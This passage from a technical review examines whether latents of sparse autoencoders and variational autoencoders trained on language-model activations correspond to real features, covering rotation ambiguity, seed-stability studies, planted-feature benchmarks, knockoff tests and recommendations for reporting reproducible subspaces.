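$$D_{KL} = \tfrac12\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2 + 1 - 1 - \log 1\right) = \tfrac12\|\mu\|^2,$$

so the model is a Top-K SAE with an L2 penalty on its latents. Baker and Li confirmed this by loading the same weights into both programs, whose losses agreed to within rounding error.

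Trained separately, the two programs nonetheless gave different results. The released vSAE explained 0.889 of the variance of the activations and the Top-K SAE with the L2 penalty 0.846. A plain Top-K SAE reached 0.900. Baker and Li traced the difference between the two equivalent models to five implementation details:

- whether the penalty starts at full strength or rises over the first 1,000 steps
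- how the encoder handles its bias
- the initial scale of the decoder
- a projection applied to the decoder's gradient
- the distribution of the initial decoder weights

After they matched all five details, the variance explained differed by 0.0003, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Details like these could easily cause a small gap between two published kinds of SAE.

The L2 penalty is also invariant to rotation, because $\|R\mu\| = \|\mu\|$. The Gaussian prior therefore doesn't favor any particular axes, and any such preference has to come from the rest of the architecture. For example, if two latents have perpendicular decoder directions of unit length and Top-K keeps one latent per input, the codes $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each reconstruct their inputs exactly. A 45-degree rotation turns them into $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$, and the penalty on each stays at 0.5.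 But Top-K now discards half of the first code's squared length, and the ReLU that the released vSAE applies to the means sets the second code's negative entry to zero.

Top-K penalizes a rotation only if the rotated code needs more than the $k$ latents it keeps. If two features are usually active together and $k$ is generous, Top-K does little to favor one pair of axes over another, and only the ReLU is left to separate them. The decoder's columns must also have unit length, but that imposes at most 2,048 conditions on a rotation with about 2.1 million angles.

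The L2 penalty does change how the model uses its dictionary. In the plain Top-K SAE, 75% of latents were active at less than a tenth of the average rate, but with the penalty almost none were. Baker and Li point out that the penalty also favours duplicate latents. A component of size $c$ adds $c^2/2$ to the penalty if one latent carries it, but only $c^2/4$ if two latents with the same direction share it equally. Duplication is the opposite of the drift towards general features that they had hypothesised, and some of the latents that became more active may be copies.

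### With sampling on, the model picks different latents each time

When the model learned its variances and sampled its codes, the variance explained fell from 0.900 to 0.329 at $\beta = 10^{-4}$, the smallest nonzero KL weight tested, and to zero at $\beta = 10^{-2}$. Removing the KL term raised the variance explained only from 0.329 to 0.351, so the prior accounts for about 4% of the drop from 0.900 to 0.329 and sampling for the rest.

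The vSAE adds noise before selecting the top latents, so the noise can change which ones are selected. In a trained Top-K SAE without noise, the smallest selected latent typically exceeds the largest unselected one by 0.0001, while the smallest noise the vSAE allows has a standard deviation of 0.05. This comparison alone overstates the damage, since swapping two latents of almost equal size near the cutoff may do little harm. But the noise was also large compared with the means. In one trained model, 71% of the latents selected in a sampled pass were outside the top 256 by mean, and 24% had a mean of exactly zero, so they were selected only because of the noise.

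Baker and Li ran the same token through the same model twice and measured the overlap between the two sets of selected latents by the Jaccard index, the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.109, against 0.067 for random sets. The two passes therefore shared about 50 of their 256 latents, compared with 32 expected by chance, so features read from a single sampled code of this model would be mostly noise. The means are still a fixed function of the input, but the decoder has been trained on the noisy codes.

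They then varied the random initialization and repeated the experiment with JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold instead of keeping a fixed number of latents active.

| Initial noise (standard deviation) | Top-K: variance explained | Top-K: overlap | JumpReLU: variance explained | JumpReLU: overlap | JumpReLU: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 122 |
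| 0.223 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 331 |
| 0.135 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 268 |
| 0.082 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 269 |
| 0.050 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 270 |
| None | 0.90 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 270 |

For Top-K, reconstruction and overlap rise together as the noise shrinks, and Baker and Li attribute the loss of reconstruction to the scrambled selection of latents. The JumpReLU results make this explanation less certain, because noise also corrupts the values of the latents that stay selected. At the lowest noise, JumpReLU's selection is far more stable than Top-K's, yet its reconstruction falls almost as far below that of its own noiseless version (0.14, against 0.15 for Top-K). As the noise falls from 0.135 to 0.050, JumpReLU's reconstruction improves while its overlap stays flat.

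Part of the shortfall also seems to come from incomplete training. Without the KL term, no term in the loss favors noise, so a fully trained encoder should shrink it to the minimum. Runs that started at the minimum explained 0.75 of the variance, but runs without a KL term explained only 0.351, apparently because training never reduced the noise enough. Longer training might therefore help, although even the runs that started at the minimum fell well short of a plain SAE.

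Baker and Li acknowledge that these results come from one small model, one layer, one dictionary size and one value of $k$. The results are also only indirect evidence about identifiability, because the study used 13 seeds to measure how consistently a configuration fits the data but did not compare the directions that different seeds learned.

### Why an ordinary VAE keeps the same latents active

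An SAE can use different latents for different inputs, which is essential if each feature is absent from most inputs. A Gaussian VAE tends to keep the same latents active for every input. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* and propose a remedy.

With a linear decoder the reason is simple. Let $w_j$ be the decoder column of latent $j$ and $\gamma$ the decoder's noise variance. The noise in latent $j$ adds

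$$\frac{\sigma_j^2\,\|w_j\|^2}{2\gamma}$$

nats to the reconstruction loss. As in the earlier linear examples, the best variance does not depend on the input. A latent is therefore informative for all inputs or for none. If the encoder tried to switch it off for one input by setting $\sigma_j = 1$, as an uninformative latent should have, the decoder would pass that noise straight into the reconstruction. To silence it, the decoder must set the whole column to zero, and then the latent is lost for every other input too.

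A nonlinear decoder can avoid this problem by keeping a few latents permanently active and using them to determine which of the others to ignore. Lu and colleagues argue that this requires a complicated decoder even for simple data, and that such a flexible decoder could instead overfit the training set through a single latent.

Their own model, VAEase, multiplies every sampled latent by a gate before decoding:

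$$\tilde z_j = (1 - \sigma_j)\,z_j.$$

The gate is closed when $\sigma_j = 1$, so the decoder receives zero, and it passes the latent almost unchanged when $\sigma_j$ is small. The noise penalty becomes $\sigma_j^2(1-\sigma_j)^2\|w_j\|^2/2\gamma$, which approaches zero as $\sigma_j$ approaches 0 or 1. The table gives the total loss, in nats, from one latent with mean 0 on an input that lacks its feature, for $w_j$ of unit length and $\gamma = 0.01$.

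| Model | Latent left on ($\sigma = 0.1$) | Latent switched off ($\sigma = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 2.3 | 50 |
| VAEase | 2.2 | 0 |

Keeping the latent on is optimal in the ordinary VAE, but switching it off is optimal in VAEase. Both models use the same isotropic Gaussian prior, and VAEase's input-dependent sparsity comes from its gate.

With the gate, the decoder receives information about $x$ that is not in the sampled code, because the encoder computes $\sigma_j$ from the input. The objective is then no longer the ELBO of an ordinary generative model, so identifiability theorems about which models share a data distribution do not directly apply. Lu and colleagues say explicitly that they use the VAE for sparse coding and not as a generative model.

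### Manifold dimension is not a count of features

Lu and colleagues prove their main theorem for data on a union of manifolds, which are smooth surfaces that can have different dimensions. Examples are three lines through the origin, or a plane and a curve. Let manifold $i$ have dimension $r_i$, and let the model have at least $\sum_i r_i$ latents. As the decoder's noise variance goes to zero, the best solutions of VAEase reconstruct the data perfectly and use exactly $r_i$ active latents on almost every input from manifold $i$. Lu and colleagues also use a counterexample, a line with one extra point mass on it, to show that an ordinary VAE cannot always do this.

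The theorem determines how many latents are active on each manifold, but not what those latents mean. Its proof builds a solution from any smooth, invertible coordinates on each manifold. Rotating those coordinates changes neither the number of active latents nor the part of the loss that the proof controls. The rest of the loss can still be lower for some axes than for others. When a gate is almost fully open, VAEase behaves like an ordinary VAE with a diagonal encoder, so within each manifold we would expect the usual tendency towards perpendicular decoder columns. If the active latents on a manifold all have equal noise, that tendency disappears and a rotation leaves the whole objective unchanged. Only one-dimensional manifolds avoid this rotational ambiguity, because they have a single active latent, though its scale can still be distorted.

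A second problem is specific to sparse features. Suppose there are three features and exactly two are active in each input, so the data lie on three planes, one for each pair. A model with one latent per feature uses two latents on every plane, as the theorem requires. A model with six latents, two reserved for each plane, also does this, but it represents the first feature differently depending on whether it occurs with the second or the third. The theorem gives no reason to prefer the shared representation. Its condition on the number of latents even provides enough for separate representations. For 16 features with three active at a time, it requires 1,680 latents.

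When features outnumber dimensions, recovering the dimension of the data does not give the number of features. For example, three features with directions 120 degrees apart in a plane produce two-dimensional data when all three can be active together, so a model that correctly finds two dimensions has still missed a feature.

### VAEase on synthetic data and activations

Lu and colleagues tested the dimension count on 500,000 points from three subspaces of dimension 4 in a 40-dimensional space, and on four curved manifolds of dimensions 5, 5, 10 and 10 in a 100-dimensional space. They then used about 2.1 million activation vectors, each with 512 entries, from an intermediate layer of a Pythia language model. No true dimension is known for these vectors, and they aimed to reconstruct them well with few active latents.

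| Method | Active latents, linear subspaces | Active latents, curved manifolds | Activations: reconstruction error | Activations: average active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 10, 10 | – | – |
| SAE, L1 penalty | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| SAE, Top-K | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 17, 21, 20, 19 | 48.0 | 87.9 |
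| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 | 39.5 | 22.5 |

On the linear subspaces, the ordinary VAE used the same 13 latents for every subspace, as the argument above predicts, and 13 is close to the total of 12 dimensions. VAEase's count was within one of the true dimension on every manifold. The Top-K SAE kept only four latents per input, but different inputs from the same subspace used different ones, so it used as many as ten across a whole subspace. That count would be wrong if there were only four latents to find, but correct if the subspace held ten sparse features in superposition.

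On the activations, VAEase had both the lowest error and the fewest active latents. It also did best on embeddings of Yelp reviews, with 16.7 active latents against 30 for Top-K, and a lower error. VAEase therefore compressed both kinds of data better than the other methods tested. But the activation experiment used 300 latents for 512 dimensions, and the embedding experiment used 512 latents for 768, so the models could not have represented more features than dimensions. Researchers usually train SAEs on activations because they believe the activations contain more features than dimensions. Lu and colleagues did not examine what the latents responded to, and they describe explaining language models as well outside the scope of their work.

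The closest test of whether the latents are meaningful used images from Fashion-MNIST. The sets of active latents for two items differed by 0.7 latents on average if the items belonged to the same class and by 2.1 if they did not. The pattern of active latents therefore carries some information about the class, but it would still do so if the latents within each pattern were arbitrarily rotated.

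### Structured Gaussian priors

Features in language often occur together, but a prior with independent latents doesn't account for this. In June 2025, the group that ran the first vSAE experiments published a toy study of priors that allow correlation. It compared an L1-penalised SAE with a VAE that had 32 latents, a linear decoder and a Gaussian prior, either isotropic or with a learned full covariance matrix. The study concluded that a correlated prior recovers the features more cleanly, and proposed priors with blocks or graphs of related features as the next step.

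The data could not have supported that conclusion. The study drew its true latents from a Gaussian with a chosen covariance, multiplied them by a fixed matrix and added Gaussian noise. The resulting data are Gaussian, so no method could find the true axes without further assumptions, and learning the prior's covariance increases the ambiguity.

Fixing the correlations in advance would not help much either. Suppose we know that two latents have unit variance and a correlation of 0.8, and build this into the prior. Then

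$$z_1' = 1.33\,z_1 - 1.67\,z_2, \qquad z_2' = 1.67\,z_1 - 1.33\,z_2$$

also have unit variance and a correlation of 0.8, and a linear decoder can undo the mixing. The same goes for any covariance matrix, including one made of blocks or derived from a graph. It changes the shape of the cloud of codes, and there are as many mixtures that preserve the new shape as there were rotations of the old one.

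The reported scores, reconstruction error and the number of nonzero latents, also would not have revealed a mixture, because rotating the active latents among themselves changes neither as long as the decoder rotates with them. On two perpendicular features of unequal variance, the SAE had an error of 0.015 with 8 active latents, and the VAE had an error of 0.010 with 12. On a random covariance matrix, the SAE had an error of 0.032 with 12 active latents, and the VAE had an error of 0.025 with 15. The VAE's lower error is unsurprising given its denser code, and it does not show whether the latents match the features. The tables also give only one VAE result for each data set, so they do not show whether the correlated prior did better than the isotropic one.

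### Laplace and spike-and-slab priors remain untested

The priors that fix the axes in theory are missing from this work. Baker and Li mention a spike-and-slab prior only as a future option. The closest published work is *Learning Sparse Sentence Encoding without Supervision* (2020), which studies sparsity in VAEs and presents a spike-and-slab prior with a Gaussian spike of vanishing width, but it encodes sentences rather than a language model's internal activations. An informal online report, *Comparison of Variational Methods in SAEs*, says that "laplace, and spike/slab priors failed", but gives too little detail to count as a negative result. The failure could mean that training was unstable, the latents collapsed or the reconstruction was poor, and none of these would show that the priors pick the wrong axes.

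A spike-and-slab encoder would avoid the worst problem of the vSAE, which is that noise in a latent's value can determine whether the latent is on. It instead gives each latent a separate probability of being on. If these probabilities are close to 0 or 1, two passes over the same token select nearly the same latents.

The spike-and-slab model would face a different difficulty at the sparsity Baker and Li used. With 256 of 2,048 latents active, the matching prior activation probability is 0.125. Switching one latent on for certain then adds 1.9 nats more to the KL penalty than leaving it off, not counting the penalty on its value, and specifying the whole active set adds about 770 nats per token. A Top-K SAE has no such penalty. The spike-and-slab model would therefore drop every latent that improves the reconstruction term by less than it adds to the KL penalty, and how many stay active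 would depend heavily on the decoder's noise variance. If that variance were fixed too high, most of the dictionary would collapse, and the experiment would look like a failure of the prior.

The ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty is the closest model to a Laplace-prior model that people currently run on activations. It approximates the most probable code under a Laplace prior but has no posterior distribution.

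## How can one test whether a latent is a feature?

Even when researchers don't know the true features, they can test whether a latent's axis depends on the random seed, the encoder or the data. They can also test whether the same method recovers features they planted. These tests are better at showing that a label is unjustified than at confirming that it is correct.

### Retrain, match and compare subspaces

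The easiest test is to train the same model several times from different seeds. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) recommend this for VAEs in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*. They align the latents before combining results because the order of the latents changes from run to run. To compare runs, one first drops collapsed latents, which have almost no divergence from the prior, then matches the remaining latents one to one and computes an MCC. SAEs trained on the same activations share a data space, so one can compare their decoder directions directly by cosine similarity.

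A low score can mean that the runs found different information, or that they found the same information along rotated axes. Comparing whole groups of latents separates these cases. Take $r$ latents from each run, transform each group linearly so that its latents are uncorrelated with unit variance, and let $C$ be the matrix of correlations between the two groups. Their agreement is

$$S = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i,j=1}^{r} C_{ij}^2.$$

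$S$ equals 1 when each group is a linear function of the other, and rotating either group does not change it. If the second run's two latents are the first run's rotated by 45 degrees, all four correlations are 0.71 or −0.71. The best one-to-one matching therefore scores 0.71, while $S = (4 \times 0.5)/2 = 1$.

Large groups agree partly by chance, because two random $r$-dimensional subspaces of an $m$-dimensional space have an average $S$ of $r/m$. A high $S$ is therefore weak evidence when $r$ is close to $m$. It also helps to choose the groups on some runs and score them on others, because a search over many groupings will find some that agree by luck.

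### Seed studies of sparse autoencoders

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differ only in the random seed used to set their initial weights. Encoder vectors and decoder vectors were matched separately, and a latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in no other run. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and a larger number of active latents reduced it.

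In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 Top-K SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one run, they counted how many other runs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Two runs would therefore be expected to share about 75% of their latents, far more than the Pythia SAEs did. However, the models and dictionary sizes differed, and the GPT-2 criterion ignored the encoder.

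The table compares several kinds of SAE on the same GPT-2 layer. Unstable latents reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, and stable ones in at least 95%. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
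| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| Top-K | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

About 8% of the Top-K SAE's latents were still unstable after training on ten billion tokens. Removing these latents harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their activating less often.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents are often different bases for the same subspace. To test this, they took the leading $r$ directions among one run's unstable decoder vectors and measured how much of another run's unstable vectors lay within their span. The span captured almost as much of the other run's vectors as of the first run's own. But the subspace is large, with an effective rank (a count of dimensions that gives less weight to little-used ones) of 450 to 500 out of 768. A random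 subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59% of any vector's squared length on average. The result is compatible with rotation, but it doesn't identify small groups of latents that rotate into one another. They acknowledge that this mechanism may not explain every unstable latent.

Disagreement between runs also does not prove that the data leave the axes undetermined. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two runs converge on the same latents if they share an objective, have enough data and reach the optimum, and if the features at that optimum are unique up to order. If any of these conditions fails, the runs can disagree. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to local optima, which would mean that training did not reach the optimum.

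### When runs agree on the wrong axes

The outcome of training is evidence that a latent is a feature only if the latent recurs across runs. A latent that appears in one run of nine could still match a real feature that the others missed, but training alone gives no reason to think so.

Agreement between runs is not enough to show that a latent is a feature, because every run may have the same bias. In the earlier example of two equally strong features 60 degrees apart, all well-trained linear VAEs with diagonal encoders would learn the same equal mixtures of the two features. The MCC would be 1 between runs but only 0.71 with the true features.

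Stability also doesn't reliably indicate which kind of SAE is most accurate. The L1 design is the most stable in the table, but no L1 SAE recovered the full dictionary in Plascencia's experiments with planted features.

Shared starting weights can produce agreement too. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed, which may explain why other researchers found matching latents in adjacent layers. Ghosh and colleagues' comparison may have a similar problem. They matched SAEs trained on 5 million tokens to a reference trained on 500 million, and in two of their three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both runs began with the same weights.

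A stronger test changes more than the seed, for example the training data, the dictionary size or the form of the encoder. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in every larger SAE. Pairs of SAEs trained on different text collections shared 26% to 59% of their features, whereas principal directions usually had no matches, and never more than 15% of them matched.

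This is the best evidence here that SAE latents reflect more than chance or the variances of one data set. However, all these SAEs still share a bias towards sparsity. Peng and colleagues also note that nobody can separate two features that always occur together in the training data. If the two occur together in every data set, each SAE could learn the same combination of them.

### Rotate the trained latents

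One can test what determines the orientation of a trained VAE's latent axes by rotating them. To do this, one chooses a rotation $R$ and replaces the decoder $f(z)$ with $f(R^\top z)$, leaving the prior unchanged. One then measures the changes in likelihood and in the ELBO separately. One can estimate the likelihood by drawing many samples of $z$ from the encoder and averaging $p(x \mid z)\,p(z)/q(z \mid x)$.

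To measure how much a rotation lowers the ELBO, one has to refit the encoder to the rotated decoder. In the running example with $A = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$, a 45-degree rotation lowers the ELBO by 0.10 nats with the best diagonal encoder. Rotating the means and keeping only the diagonal of the rotated covariance would overstate this loss as 0.12 nats.

| Likelihood | ELBO | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
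| Unchanged | Unchanged | The axes are arbitrary |
| Unchanged | Falls | The encoder's restrictions chose the axes |
| Falls | Falls | The prior disfavours this rotation, and the encoder may too |

Under an isotropic Gaussian prior, the likelihood cannot change, so any measured change is an error in the estimate. In the 60-degree example, turning the learned blends back into the true features lowers the ELBO, which, taken alone, could look like support for the blends. But the likelihood stays the same, so the drop in the ELBO comes from the encoder. If either the likelihood or the ELBO clearly rises, training probably stopped short of the best solution.

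If rotating the latents lowers the likelihood, this rules out only the rotations tested. Under a Laplace prior, for example, a ReLU decoder can undo the earlier slide along the prior's diamond-shaped contours without lowering the likelihood, and testing a fixed rotation would never reveal that alternative. SAEs have no likelihood, so for them one can measure only the change in the training loss.

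### Look for nearly equal posterior variances

With a Gaussian prior, the encoder's variances show which axes are poorly determined without any retraining. Suppose the encoder matches the true posterior, and let $\rho$ be the ratio of two latents' posterior variances. A 45-degree rotation of that pair, which is the worst case, lowers the ELBO by

$$\log\frac{1 + \rho}{2\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

With a nonlinear decoder, the ratio varies between inputs, so one averages this penalty over the data. A ratio of 1.1 gives only 0.001 nats. In Rolínek and colleagues' experiment with stretched features, the runs still disagreed on the axes at a ratio of about 1.4, but nearly all found the same axes at about 2.3. On that limited evidence, a pair with variances within a factor of two of each other is suspect.

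Very different variances show that the encoder favours particular axes, but those axes may still mix features. This can happen when two features of unequal strength have directions that are not perpendicular. The check is also of little use under a sparse prior, which can penalise a rotation even when the variances are equal.

### Plant known features

Synthetic data let a researcher compare latents with the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many are correlated, and 10,880 of them form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if its parent is. They describe this as a lower-bound test. The data are sums of sparse features by construction, so an SAE that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on a real language model. None of the SAEs they tested recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs, which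 train the early part of the dictionary to reconstruct the data by itself, had the best latents despite poor reconstruction.

Passing such a test shows that the method works when features resemble the planted ones. The data should therefore include cases where the method is likely to fail, such as features of equal strength, Gaussian features and features that nearly always occur together.

The score itself is also worth testing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds control SAEs with random weights or a shuffled decoder, and a perfect SAE built from the true directions. A score that does not rank the perfect SAE far above the random ones cannot measure recovery of those directions.

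Planted features can also show why runs disagree. Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them confined to a single plane. Their SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They call the features in the plane non-identifiable as individual latents, yet the data contain information about them. They took inputs on which one unstable latent was active, added the reconstruction error back to that latent's contribution, and clustered the results. The cluster centres matched the planted directions much better than the latents had. This method is impractical because it requires knowing the number of features in advance, but the result suggests that the failure came from the SAE rather than the data.

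### Why three common checks do not settle the matter

Low reconstruction error is the weakest of the usual arguments that a latent is a feature, since a rotated code reconstructs the data just as well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with some far more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, Top-K, recovered 43%.

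Real activations show a similar gap. In Ghosh and colleagues' study of Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction after 5 million tokens was only slightly worse than after 500 million. But by Paulo and Belrose's criterion, one type of SAE shared 2% of its latents with the 500-million-token reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million.

A plausible label is also easy to get. Researchers often have a language model describe a latent and then score how well the description predicts when the latent is active. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and a score of 0.87, although its best match in a second run had a similarity of only 0.10. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could also get high scores, but comparing seeds showed that few of those latents were stable.

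Changing a latent and watching the output is more informative, but a blend of features has an effect too. Lang and colleagues vary one latent at a time and measure how much each output varies. For small changes, the effect of latent $k$ on output $j$ is proportional to $J_{jk}^2$, where $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian. A rotation replaces $J$ with $JR^\top$, which redistributes these effects among the latents but preserves their sum for each output:

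| Squared effect on | Original latents | After a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| First measurement | 4 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Second measurement | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The original latents look cleaner than the rotated ones because each affects one measurement. Lang and colleagues propose an index of this separation. The index is useful if true features act on separate outputs, but if the true loadings were the rotated ones, the wrong latents would score better.

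Editing a language model's activations can show that the model uses a direction. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, where claims near the top require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. But a model that uses two features will also respond to an edit along a mixture of them.

Korznikov and colleagues tested all three checks on SAEs that had some parts fixed at random values, or decoder directions kept close to random starting points. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for labels, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for targeted edits, against 0.72. Their reconstruction was somewhat worse, at 0.79 against 0.85. An SAE can therefore score well without freely learned directions. The rest of each restricted SAE was still free to learn, though, so these results don't show that trained SAEs learn nothing.

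### Knockoffs and false discoveries

With thousands of latents, some will correlate with any label by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents that have the same correlations as the originals but carry no further information about the label. A classifier receives both sets, and each latent gets the score $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, the size of its coefficient minus that of its copy.

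If a latent is irrelevant, its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of scores at or below $-t$, written $N_-(t)$, therefore estimates how many of the $N_+(t)$ scores at or above $t$ are false discoveries. The method selects the latents that reach the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q,$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share of false discoveries. Enkhbayar applied it to the 512 most active latents of an SAE on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With $q = 0.1$, it selected 129 latents.

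The guarantee is only approximate here, because the copies come from a Gaussian model. One of the selected latents is zero on about 95% of inputs, which a Gaussian copy cannot reproduce. A latent that detects French need not help to classify film reviews, so Enkhbayar's further conclusion that the other 75% of latents are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow.

Knockoffs test whether a latent is associated with a label, and rotated latents can pass this test. Suppose the label is whether a face smiles. In the disentangled model, only latent 7 encodes smiling. In the rotated model, smiling equals $(z_7 + z_8)/\sqrt{2}$, so both latents help predict the label, and with enough data the method should select both. Statistically, both would be true discoveries, even though neither latent alone would be the smile feature.

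### What to report when only a subspace is reproducible

If runs agree on a subspace but not on its axes, researchers should report the subspace, with its dimension, its agreement across runs, the agreement expected by chance and the scores from matching latents one to one. They should also state what varied between runs, because changing only the seed is a weaker test than changing the data. Individual latents that recur can still be reported separately, with their recurrence rates and the similarity threshold used.

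Claims about the subspace should rely on quantities that a rotation preserves, such as distances between codes, how accurately all the latents together predict a property, and how the output changes when the whole subspace is removed. In the smile-and-angle example, $z_7^2 + z_8^2$ is the same in both models, and a linear classifier given both latents detects smiles equally well in either. One can therefore write that latents 7 and 8 together encode smiling and head angle, but not that latent 7 encodes smiling.

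With labelled examples, one can fit a direction within the subspace to predict smiling. That direction may be useful and may recur in every run, but one should report that the labels selected it.
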